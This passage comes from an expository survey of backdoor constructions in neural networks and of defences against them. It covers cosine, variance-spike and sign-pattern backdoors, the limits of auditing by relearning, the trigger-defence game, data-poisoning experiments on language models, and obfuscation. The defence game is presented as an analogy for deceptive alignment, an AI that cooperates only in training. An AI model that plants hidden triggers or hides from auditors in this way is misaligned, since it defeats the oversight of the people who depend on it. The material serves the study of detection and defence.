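They don't describe the outsider's method, but a rough calculation shows why one should exist. Take a random change r of length 1. For each feature, gᵢ·r behaves like a standard normal number, so it moves that feature's cosine to an almost uniformly random point in its cycle. Averaged over all such changes, the new score is the old score times e^(−2π²), or about three billionths of it. If nearly all the changes left the score clearly positive, the average could not be so close to zero, so some must reverse the sign or bring the score close to zero. An outsider should typically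 find one after a few tries. The key in the example is 63 times as long as r. The classifier treats applications separated by much more than 1 as unrelated, so adding the key is not a small change by the classifier's own measure of similarity.

The calculation doesn't use the pancakes, so it also applies to an honest cosine network, as indistinguishability requires. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do, with length d^ε for an arbitrarily small ε instead of about √d. The correction shows that, for this construction, natural adversarial examples are closer to the original input than the planted ones.

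### A variance spike in a ReLU layer

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second construction that uses a more common feature, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs gᵢ·x if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Their classifier averages m such features and approves if the average exceeds a threshold. For an application of length 1, each gᵢ·x has variance 1 and the average feature value is about 0.40.

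The dishonest firm draws the weights with slightly more variance, 1 + θ instead of 1, along one secret direction ν. This direction is sparse, meaning it involves only a few of the inputs. Adding a multiple of ν to an application makes the gᵢ·x vary more, which raises the average above the threshold. To detect the tampering, an auditor has to solve sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether some unknown sparse direction has extra variance.

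The evidence that this is hard comes from graph theory. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among n people are friends or strangers. Someone may then choose k people at random and make them all friends with one another, forming a clique. The planted clique problem is to decide whether this second step took place. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) shows how to convert this problem into sparse PCA, so an efficient detector for the variance spike would also detect cliques. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) reports that no known polynomial-time algorithm reliably detects cliques much smaller than √n, despite decades of work. Researchers have also proved that several restricted classes of algorithm fail.

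But the conjecture only rules out a constant advantage, and Ghosal and colleagues set the limit at one third. Planting a clique adds friendships, so counting friendships gives some information. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (Nagda and Raghavendra, 2025) proves that, if the conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than this count. With a million people and a clique of 251, the count has an advantage of about 1.8%. The advantage tends to zero as the number of people, n, grows, but only as a power of 1/n, so it is not negligible. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which extends the approach to trained image classifiers, therefore assumes only that the advantage in detecting sparse PCA tends to zero. Nagda and Raghavendra also construct other ways of planting a clique that push the advantage below any chosen power of 1/n, but these results are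 about graphs and don't directly repair the network construction.

In the network, the auditor can add up the squares of all the weights, much like counting friendships. With m features and d inputs, the total without a backdoor has mean md and standard deviation √(2md), and the spike adds mθ on average. If m = d and θ = 1, the total shifts by 0.71 standard deviations, which gives the auditor an advantage of about 28%. At θ = 0.05 the advantage drops to 1.4%. Goldwasser and colleagues state their lemma for m proportional to d and allow a spike of any bounded size, but this test shows that the spike has to shrink as the network grows for the backdoor to stay hidden.

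A spike that small is of little use to the firm. When θ = 0.05, adding 3ν to a typical application raises the average feature from 0.40 to 1.29. Adding any other vector of length 3 at right angles to the application raises it to 1.26, and making the application four times as large raises it to 1.60. An outsider could make either of these last two changes without the key. Goldwasser and her co-authors say they did not try to optimise the construction. The construction shows that a variance spike can be hard to see, but not that the key holder gains much from it.

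### One pattern of signs that balances a hundred lists

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor that gives the trainer a provable advantage over outsiders. It relies on an old puzzle, which is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each of 10,000 standard normal numbers so that the total is as close to zero as possible. Random signs typically give a total about 100 away from zero. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ choices of signs, and the best of them give a total within roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of zero. No known efficient algorithm gets close to that. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, prove that an efficient algorithm much better than the best one known, from 1982, would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

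The puzzle is easy for someone who can choose the signs first and then adjust the numbers. Suppose the signs are (+, −, +, +) and the numbers are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and −0.8. The signed total is 1.2. Shifting each number by 0.3 in the direction that reduces the total gives 0.2, −0.9, 0 and −1.1, whose signed total is zero. With 10,000 numbers, the signed total is around 100, so each number has to shift by only about 0.01.

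Each of the m rows of a network's first-layer weight matrix A is such a list. The dishonest trainer draws a random pattern of signs z, then draws every row so that z almost balances it. The theorem covers networks that satisfy three constraints.

- The first layer is a random matrix with standard normal entries that turns n inputs into a much smaller number m of outputs, and training leaves it frozen.
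- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by very much (in mathematical terms, they are bi-Lipschitz).
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The frozen random layer has a legitimate use, because a random matrix of this kind reduces the number of dimensions while approximately preserving the distances between data points (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). The limit on the later layers means that two inputs can give nearly the same final output only if their outputs after the first layer are already nearly the same. The problem is hard because the inputs must be whole numbers. If they could be arbitrary real numbers, an outsider could use Gaussian elimination to find a change to the input that has no effect on the first layer's output, since the layer has fewer outputs than inputs.

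To use the backdoor, the key holder adds z to an input x, which changes every entry of x by 1. The first layer's output changes by Az, which is almost zero, so the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z. Adding 50z has almost as little effect, as long as the entries stay in range.

In the loan example, the signature and cosine backdoors turn a refusal into an approval through a change meant to look small. The new backdoor instead makes the network ignore a large change. A key holder could exploit this where the difference ought to matter, for instance by making an image-matching system treat two different pictures as the same. But the backdoor doesn't provide small edits that cause misclassification, and because the pattern z is random, the trainer can't choose which meaningful change the network will ignore.

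### Why the tampered matrix looks ordinary

The distributions of honest and tampered weights are close here, unlike in the cosine construction, where the difference is large but hard to compute. Let N(A) be the number of sign patterns that almost balance every row of A. The trainer knows one such pattern, but even an honest matrix has many. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the expected number is about 10²⁰ if a row counts as balanced when its total is within 2 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 100 of zero.

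The tampering procedure slightly favours matrices with more balancing patterns, because the trainer picks the pattern first. Similarly, if you choose a family by picking a child at random from a school register, a family with four children is four times as likely to come up as a family with one. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the probability density of a tampered matrix A is exactly the honest density multiplied by N(A), the number of balancing patterns A has, and rescaled. A matrix with twice the average number of patterns is therefore twice as likely to come up as it would be under honest sampling. If every matrix had the same number of patterns, the two distributions would be identical.

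So the proof has to show that N(A) hardly varies. The standard way is to divide the average of N² by the square of the average of N, which gives 1 if N never varies. Computing the average of N² means considering pairs of sign patterns. The probability that both patterns in a pair balance a given row is at most 1/√(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the two events were independent, where ρ is the pair's correlation (the fraction of positions where they agree minus the fraction where they disagree). Two random patterns of length 10,000 typically have a correlation of about 0.01, so this factor is about 1.00005 per row and 1.005 over 100 rows. Very similar patterns have much larger factors, but such pairs are so rare that they contribute almost nothing. The small variation that remains comes from the enormous number of nearly uncorrelated pairs.

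A general inequality converts this ratio into a bound on the total variation distance of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For m = 100 and n = 10,000, √(m/n) is 0.1. The typical pairs alone would give a distance of at most 0.05, but with the logarithmic factor the bound is about 0.2 times an unstated constant. The later layers don't affect the bound, because the trainer builds them from A by the same procedure in both cases.

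### How far the key holder is ahead

Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that remains when the key holder adds z. If the strength is above one, the key holder can make the outputs closer than any efficient outsider can.

The limit on what someone can do without the key again comes from lattice problems. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), by the same three researchers and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, shows that it is hard to find different whole-number inputs that a random matrix maps to nearly the same output. Together with the work of Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, this implies that no efficient algorithm can bring all m totals below about 1 without the key, if worst-case lattice problems are hard. The best known algorithm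 for sign patterns gets totals of around √m, which is 10 in the example, while the key holder gets about 10⁻²⁸.

The resulting strength is at least about 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by the factor by which the later layers can distort distances. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, so the strength is about 10²⁷ before that division. The theorem uses leaky ReLUs, which pass positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small slope, commonly 0.01. With that slope, each layer of them can multiply the distortion by 100. In a network ten layers deep whose later weight matrices cause no distortion of their own, the guaranteed strength falls to about 10⁷, and at fourteen layers it drops below one. These figures are lower bounds, so the actual strength may be greater.

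Finite precision is a further limit, because the theorem assumes the weights have as many digits as the construction needs. If the trainer stores them as ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding alone leaves each total at around a millionth instead of 10⁻²⁸. That is still far below what outsiders can achieve, but most of the factor of 10²⁷ is lost.

The security proof also has to account for outsiders seeing a tampered matrix, since the lattice results concern honest ones. Suppose an outsider's algorithm found near-collisions in 10% of tampered networks. The distributions of tampered and honest matrices differ slightly, but they are close enough that the algorithm would also find near-collisions in at least about 1% of honest networks (the square of 10%, divided by a factor close to 1). That would contradict the hardness assumption, so an outsider can't exploit the tampering.

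In one of two small experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues hid a pattern in single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs, then ran several algorithms that looked for competing patterns. The planted pattern gave outputs of length around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest outputs the algorithms found had lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. But the planted values are much smaller than the theorem allows at these sizes. An untampered matrix would almost certainly contain no pattern with outputs that short, so an auditor with unlimited time could recognise the tampering. The researchers suggest that efficient auditors may still be unable to, but they leave this open. Their evidence is that every row of the matrix with 30 outputs passed a standard test of normality. This evidence is weak, because the test examines rows one at a time and the hidden pattern is a relation among all of them.

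In the other experiment, they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's frozen first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 features, and a linear classifier on top of the network reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most about 84% for linear models. This shows that a network can satisfy the three constraints and still learn something useful. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the guaranteed strength is below one at these sizes. Here n/m is about 3, so 2^(n/m) is only about 8.

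A trainer could also use the hidden pattern honestly, as proof of authorship. If the trainer reveals z, anyone can check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could have produced such a z efficiently. Once z is revealed, however, anyone can present it, so proving authorship repeatedly would require a zero-knowledge proof.

### Catching a trainer who tampers with many models

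An advantage of order √(m/n) is small but not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test achieves it up to the logarithmic factor. The auditor sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. Forcing a row to balance z removes one of its n independent components, which lowers the row's expected sum of squares from n to about n − 1. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the total averages 1,000,000 for untampered matrices and 999,900 for tampered ones, each with a standard deviation of about 1,414. If the auditor sets the cut-off at 999,950, 51.4% of tampered matrices and 48.6% of untampered ones fall below it.

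This is nearly useless for a single model, but an auditor who examines many models from the same firm can add their totals together. The following calculation is an inference from the published test, not a theorem in the literature. If the firm tampers independently with T models, the combined total drops by Tm while its standard deviation grows only to √(2Tmn), so the drop is √(Tm/2n) standard deviations. It becomes noticeable when T is around n/m, which is 100 in the example, and keeps growing as T increases.

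| Models tampered with | Drop in standard deviations | Chance of error in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 48.6% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 13% |
| 2,200 | 3.3 | 5% |

So about n/m models are enough to give a real signal, and a confident accusation requires roughly twenty times as many. If the advantage were negligible, no feasible number of models would be enough.

A firm that reuses the same z to save effort is much easier to catch. After n/m models, the auditor has n rows of n weights, and one pattern almost exactly balances all of them. Independent random rows would almost never have this property, and ordinary linear algebra finds the pattern. In the example, 100 models would reveal both the tampering and the key.

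The sum-of-squares test detects the construction as published, but a firm that knew about the test could evade it by rescaling the rows so that their lengths follow the honest distribution, without disturbing the balance. The auditor would then need another test, and it is not clear how large an advantage any test would have.

### What has to stay fixed

In all three constructions the firm tampers only with the random numbers, and the first layer must then keep its initial values. Training adjusts every layer in most neural networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that. For the sign-pattern backdoor, a training step changes a row by some combination of the training inputs, which has no particular relation to z. A change of length 1 therefore typically moves the row's signed total by about 1. The row has length around 100, so once training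 has changed it by 1%, its signed total has gone from 10⁻²⁸ to about 1, and the proof no longer gives the key holder any advantage.

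## Hardness of learning, for the auditor and for the attacker

An auditor who can't spot tampering in the weights could try to rebuild the honest classifier instead. The bank would collect ordinary applications and the classifier's decisions on them, train its own model on this data, and use the copy in place of the original. Triggers are so rare that the data would almost certainly include none, so the copy would learn only the ordinary behaviour. This works if the classifier's function is easy enough to learn from examples. Learnability also matters to an attacker who can backdoor a network only by training it on examples.

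### How many examples, and how much computing

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard definition of learning from examples, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. An unknown function f belongs to a known class. The learner receives random inputs x from a distribution D, each with its label f(x), and outputs a hypothesis that predicts labels. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and 1/δ.

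Suppose a classifier approves every loan up to a secret limit. A learner can guess that the limit is the largest approved amount it has seen, and this guess is wrong only for amounts between it and the true limit. The chance that 300 random examples all miss the 1% of applications just below the limit is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the learner misclassifies at most 1% of applications after 300 examples.

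The number of examples needed to learn a class depends mainly on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For loan limits the dimension is 1, because no limit approves the larger of two amounts and refuses the smaller. For a weighted sum of five fields with an adjustable cut-off, it is 6. A class of VC dimension d requires roughly d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

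Labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2ᵈ different functions, so a class whose members all have descriptions of R bits has VC dimension at most R. For networks with a million 32-bit weights, the bound is 32 million. The number of examples needed for learning therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but the computation that turns those examples into a good hypothesis can be infeasible.

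### Functions with a key inside

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant used the security of public-key encryption to prove that some functions are hard to learn. Anyone with a public key can encrypt as many messages as they like, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of the decryption function. A learner that could learn decryption from these examples could read other people's messages.

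For instance, with the modulus 55 = 5 × 11, encrypting 7 by cubing it gives 343, which leaves remainder 13 when divided by 55. Someone who knows the two primes can work out that raising 13 to the 27th power recovers 7. To keep the computation shallow, Kearns and Valiant include the ciphertext and its repeated squares in each input, which here are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Decryption then only has to multiply the numbers picked out by the secret exponent 27, and 13 × 4 × 36 × 31 leaves remainder 7.

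If cube roots modulo a product of two large unknown primes are hard to find, no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC-learn Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists the conditions, including that both primes leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Similar assumptions give the same result for constant-depth circuits of majority gates, which closely resemble neurons and output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later used stronger encryption to extend several of these results to learners that can choose their own inputs.

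These theorems cover improper learners, which may output any efficiently computable hypothesis, not just a circuit of the kind they are learning. That matters because the bank doesn't care what form its copy takes. But the theorems are distribution-free, meaning they rule out only learners that succeed for every input distribution. The hard distribution consists of ciphertexts, so learning might be easier on loan applications.

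Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, prove hardness for small neural networks and for more natural inputs. They start from a pseudorandom generator that computes each output bit from a fixed number of secret bits. The wiring, meaning which secret bits feed which output bit, is public. They treat each output bit's wiring as an input and the bit as its label, so the secret bits define the function to learn. To test whether a string came from the generator, one trains a learner on some of these pairs and checks it on the rest. Its error is small if the labels came from the generator and about one half if they were random. An efficient learner would therefore break the generator. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every fixed power of n, some generator of this kind stretches n bits to that length and limits efficient distinguishers to an advantage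 of at most 1/3.

Under this assumption, networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs are hard to learn on some distribution of bit strings, even if the number of hidden neurons grows arbitrarily slowly with n. Daniely and Vardi also prove hardness for normally distributed inputs, but they need a deeper network. For a fixed number k of hidden neurons, a stronger assumption implies that learning on bit strings takes time at least about n^(k/21). With 42 neurons this bound is only n², so it does not rule out copying a very small network quickly.

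Hardness results extend beyond contrived weights. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) studies networks with random first-layer weights, drawn for instance from a normal distribution. If it is hard to distinguish random logical formulas from satisfiable ones, then no efficient learner can succeed on most of these networks for every input distribution, even with only about log²n hidden neurons. The hard distribution may depend on the weights.

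### Noise-free labels and chosen queries

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) study a setting that favours the learner, in which the inputs are independent normal numbers and the labels are the network's exact outputs. They assume that learning with rounding is hard even for algorithms allowed slightly more than polynomial time. This problem is a variant of LWE in which each equation's right-hand side is rounded to a coarse grid instead of receiving a random error. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn two-hidden-layer ReLU networks to an arbitrarily small inverse-polynomial squared error. The known proofs that learning with rounding is as hard as LWE allow too few equations to apply here, so the hardness of learning with rounding is a separate conjecture in this setting.

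The proof converts a hard problem about whole numbers into one about normally distributed inputs. In its simplest form, the sign of each input supplies one bit, and the network computes a hard function of the bits. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output can't jump when an input crosses zero. Daniely and Vardi handled this by forcing the output to zero whenever any input is too close to zero. Chen and colleagues use a different construction that needs one fewer layer. Its output is zero on nearly all inputs and depends on the hard function only on a small fraction of them.

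A copy that always outputs zero would therefore have a small average error on these networks. The learner can't recover their rare behaviour, which is where an auditor would look for a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also consider learners that can query the network on any input. If LWE is hard, these learners can't get the squared error below 1/16 for networks with some constant number of layers. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, an older one from number theory, gives the same result for six hidden layers. The hard networks compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, even someone who chooses the inputs. But an efficient algorithm can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer from queries.

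| Functions | Inputs | What the learner receives | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth | An unfavourable distribution | Random examples | Cube roots modulo a product of two primes are hard |
| One hidden layer, slowly growing width | An unfavourable distribution of bit strings | Random examples | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Two hidden layers | Normal | Random examples without noise | Learning with rounding is hard |
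| A constant number of layers | Normal | Answers to any queries | LWE or decisional Diffie–Hellman is hard |

Chen and colleagues also prove, without any unproven assumption, a limit on learners that see only averages over the data, each with a small error, as many provable learning methods do. To learn networks with two hidden layers, such learners need either more than polynomially many averages or more precision than a polynomial number of examples can supply. For networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that learning is hard under CLWE when the labels contain a little random noise.

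These results mean that an auditor with black-box access has no general, efficient method for reconstructing a model's function. They don't show that any particular loan classifier is hard to copy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the results for threshold networks make no assumption about the data, so they don't imply that practical networks are unlearnable. An honest firm trained its own model on examples with a feasible procedure, so a bank with similar data could do the same and get a comparable model, though not necessarily the same function.

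An auditor with white-box access already has the function, so hardness of learning doesn't prevent them from examining it, but it does remove one way of getting a clean version for comparison.

### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

The bank might only need to decide, as each application arrives, whether the classifier's answer is genuine, which may not require a complete clean copy. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

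1. The attacker picks an input distribution D and an honest function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give x* the opposite label from f, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

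The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D, while the attacker knows the defender's method. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to commit to f before seeing it. Otherwise even a very simple class can be impossible to defend. Suppose each function in the class approves exactly one application and refuses all others, and D is uniform. An attacker who saw x* first could choose f to approve only x*, and f* to approve only some other random application. Whether given f with a random input or f* with x*, the defender sees a function that approves one random application, along with an unrelated application that the function refuses. The defender can't distinguish the two cases with any amount of computation,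 even though the class has VC dimension 1.

If the attacker must choose f before knowing the random trigger x*, then x* is almost certainly an application that f refuses. The backdoored function has to approve x*, so it must be the function that approves x* and nothing else. The defender sees that x* is the only application the function approves and reports a backdoor.

Because the trigger is random, the game can represent a firm that alters the classifier to favour one ordinary customer, but not the signature backdoor, whose triggers contain valid signatures that ordinary applications never have. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that random triggers make defence easier than in its own model, where the attacker picks specific inputs, although the attacker's freedom to choose the function makes defence harder.

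Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They say the analogy is flawed because the game's trigger is random, whereas nothing would randomise the inputs that lead a deceptive system to stop cooperating.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best confidence is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)), where d is the VC dimension, Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor, and 1/2 is the confidence of a random guess. The proof shows that the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, with 1/2 replacing either bound that falls below it. For d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, it lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. For the same d and ε = 0.01, it is at most 50.5%.

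A backdoor that changes fewer inputs is therefore easier to flag when its trigger arrives, even though it is harder to find by random testing.

To reach the 98.5%, the defender relearns the function many times. In each round it draws 20,000 inputs from D, labels them with the suspect function, and uses this labeled sample to predict the label of the input in question. The chance that the sample includes any input on which f and f* differ is at most 20,000 × 10⁻⁵, or 20%. If it includes none, every label agrees with the honest function, and a prediction method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth errs on a random input with probability at most d/20,001, about 0.5%.

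After, say, 2,000 rounds with fresh samples, the defender raises the alarm if more than half of the predictions contradict the suspect function's label. By the bounds in the proof, this gives a false alarm on at most 1% of clean inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers. Clean inputs and triggers are equally likely, so the overall failure rate is at most 1.5%. Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate, but they would also be more likely to include altered inputs.

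The upper limit on confidence comes from an attacker who uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and random labels, and puts the remaining probability on the last. If the trigger is one of the d − 1, flipping its label produces another random labelling, so the defender can only guess.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method takes exponential time in general. But if the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that learner to make the predictions, and the whole defence runs in polynomial time, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defence only requires ε to be smaller than some inverse polynomial, so that the learner's samples usually avoid the altered inputs.

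### Classes that are easier to defend than to learn

The converse fails, at least when programs can consult a random oracle, an idealised public function whose answers are independent coin tosses. Let each n-bit key define a function that sends x to the oracle's answer on the key followed by x. With high probability, no efficient algorithm can learn this class, because without searching through the keys it can infer almost nothing about unseen labels from the ones it has seen. But any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* that rarely differs from f, and a defender who never raises the alarm wins.

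That defence is trivial, and Christiano and colleagues give a second example in which the attacker can plant a trigger. Each function in the class may have its value overridden at one input, and that input is listed openly in the function's description. The defender checks whether the input it is given matches the listed one. The class remains just as hard to learn.

Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the oracle, but they have no proof, and they know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. One candidate is the class of logarithmic-depth circuits that Kearns and Valiant studied, but it is not known whether that class has an efficient defence. For polynomial-size circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation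 exist.

Decision trees are a more concrete example of how defence can take less computation than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, going left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf that holds the label. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspicious input and check how deep the leaf is, without using any other examples.

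For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, the defender raises the alarm if random inputs reach the leaf with probability at most 0.01/1,000 = 10⁻⁵, which means the leaf is at depth 17 or more. In an honest tree, such leaves together receive at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 1% of random inputs, so false alarms are rare.

Now suppose the attacker's tree differs from the honest one on fewer than one input in 10¹⁰. Because the trigger is random, it reaches a leaf of depth at most 16 in the honest tree with probability at least 99%. When it does, let t be the depth of the leaf it reaches in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input too. Such inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−(16+t) of all inputs. Since this fraction must be below 10⁻¹⁰, t is at least 18, and the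 defender raises the alarm.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. The defence may be difficult to extend to other functions. For logical formulas, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found two formulas that differ on a single input and defeat this check. In the altered formula, every gate receives each possible combination of inputs with probability at least 1/8 when the formula is run on random inputs. For the check to work, the defender would first have to rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the exception.

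### When the attacker has to teach the backdoor

In the game, the attacker can write down any f* in the class. An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less freedom, because the training procedure must learn which inputs are triggers. Kaneko uses this requirement to limit which backdoors an attacker can install by poisoning data. Under Kaneko's strict definition, the trigger rule may affect training only through the labels of examples drawn at random from a distribution D. The architecture, initial weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on the rule. The attacker may choose D, but must use the same D to judge whether the backdoor works.

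Suppose training succeeds, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen response on nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs. One can then classify an input as a trigger or not by running the model and checking for that response. Training followed by this check is a learner for the trigger rule, with error no greater than the backdoor's. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient training procedure can install it from labels alone. For example, an attacker can't use poisoned labels to install a pseudorandom function that works on new inputs.

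Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko gives two results about reconstructing the rule. The first bounds the sample size but not the computing time. If the defender's model class contains the rule and has VC dimension d, about d/ε labelled examples are enough for error ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and some rules in the class need about that many. For large language models, d is so large that this bound is loose. The second result builds on the first to get a polynomial-time algorithm, by assuming that the defender can efficiently find a nearly best-fitting model. This assumption fails for classes rich enough to contain one-way functions.

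The other result, in which the defender reruns the attacker's training procedure, doesn't assume that fitting is efficient, because any procedure the attacker could use is efficient. The defender must know the procedure and have examples from D with correct trigger labels. A poisoned rule can therefore go unnoticed while its triggers stay hidden, but such a defender can uncover it with enough of these examples.

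### Experiments with poisoned language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 integers below 1,024. Under the secret rule, a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its integers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the easy version, only one secret position had a non-zero weight. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, as in learning with rounding. The attacker and defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples.

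With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sides' models were within two percentage points of 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Sixteen integers are too few for cryptographic security, as Kaneko acknowledges, so the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on this rule, but another efficient algorithm might succeed.

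In the second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, using sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. For every k, their median sample sizes were equal or one step apart. In a similar comparison on three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, the attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

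The second experiment also included defenders who had to find their own triggers. They used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely trigger strings, and labelled its suggestions by running the backdoored model on them. With one or two strings, these defenders needed no extra examples, and with three to eight they needed about one step more. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples. So for simple rules, white-box access alone was enough to get useful examples.

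In the first experiment, models trained on the hard rule couldn't apply it to new lists, but they distinguished the triggers they had trained on from the other training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy. An attacker who kept those training triggers could still use many of them. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) relates vulnerability to poisoning to this capacity to memorise. If the triggers are just a memorised list, a defender who recovers some of them has no rule from which to work out the rest.

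## Obfuscated networks

The defence for decision trees works because the auditor can see how the tree reaches its answer. An attacker can try to hide how a program works by obfuscating it, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same function at a comparable speed but nobody can understand the code. Honest firms also have reasons to obfuscate. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a model's weights can reveal a firm's methods and some of its training data, and they compare obfuscation to the way Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source.

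Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that anyone with the code could learn only what they could have learned by submitting inputs and reading outputs. White-box access would then reveal no more than black-box access. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method achieves this for all programs.

The counterexample uses the fact that one program's code can be another program's input. Program A outputs a secret string b if its input is another secret string a, and otherwise outputs 0. Program B takes a program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Anyone who has working code for both, however scrambled, can feed A to B and see a 1. Someone who can only query them has no code for A to give to B, and will almost certainly never guess a, so A looks like a program that always outputs 0. The code for these programs therefore always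 reveals something that queries don't. The programs are contrived, so the proof doesn't show that a loan classifier can't be obfuscated.

Barak and his colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Under iO, if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, the two programs might compute (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, with padding to make them equally long.

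The definition implies that iO hides as much as any method could at a given program size, though it doesn't name anything that the obfuscator must hide. Obfuscating a plainly written program gives a result indistinguishable from obfuscating the most confusing program of the same size that computes the same function. The obfuscated plain program therefore hides whatever the confusing one would have hidden.

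An obfuscator with unlimited time can achieve iO by replacing each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that computes the same function. If P = NP, it could do this efficiently, but then no one-way functions would exist and the obfuscation would be useless for hiding secrets. The theorems below that use iO therefore also assume that one-way functions exist.

### Four assumptions and an unknown bill

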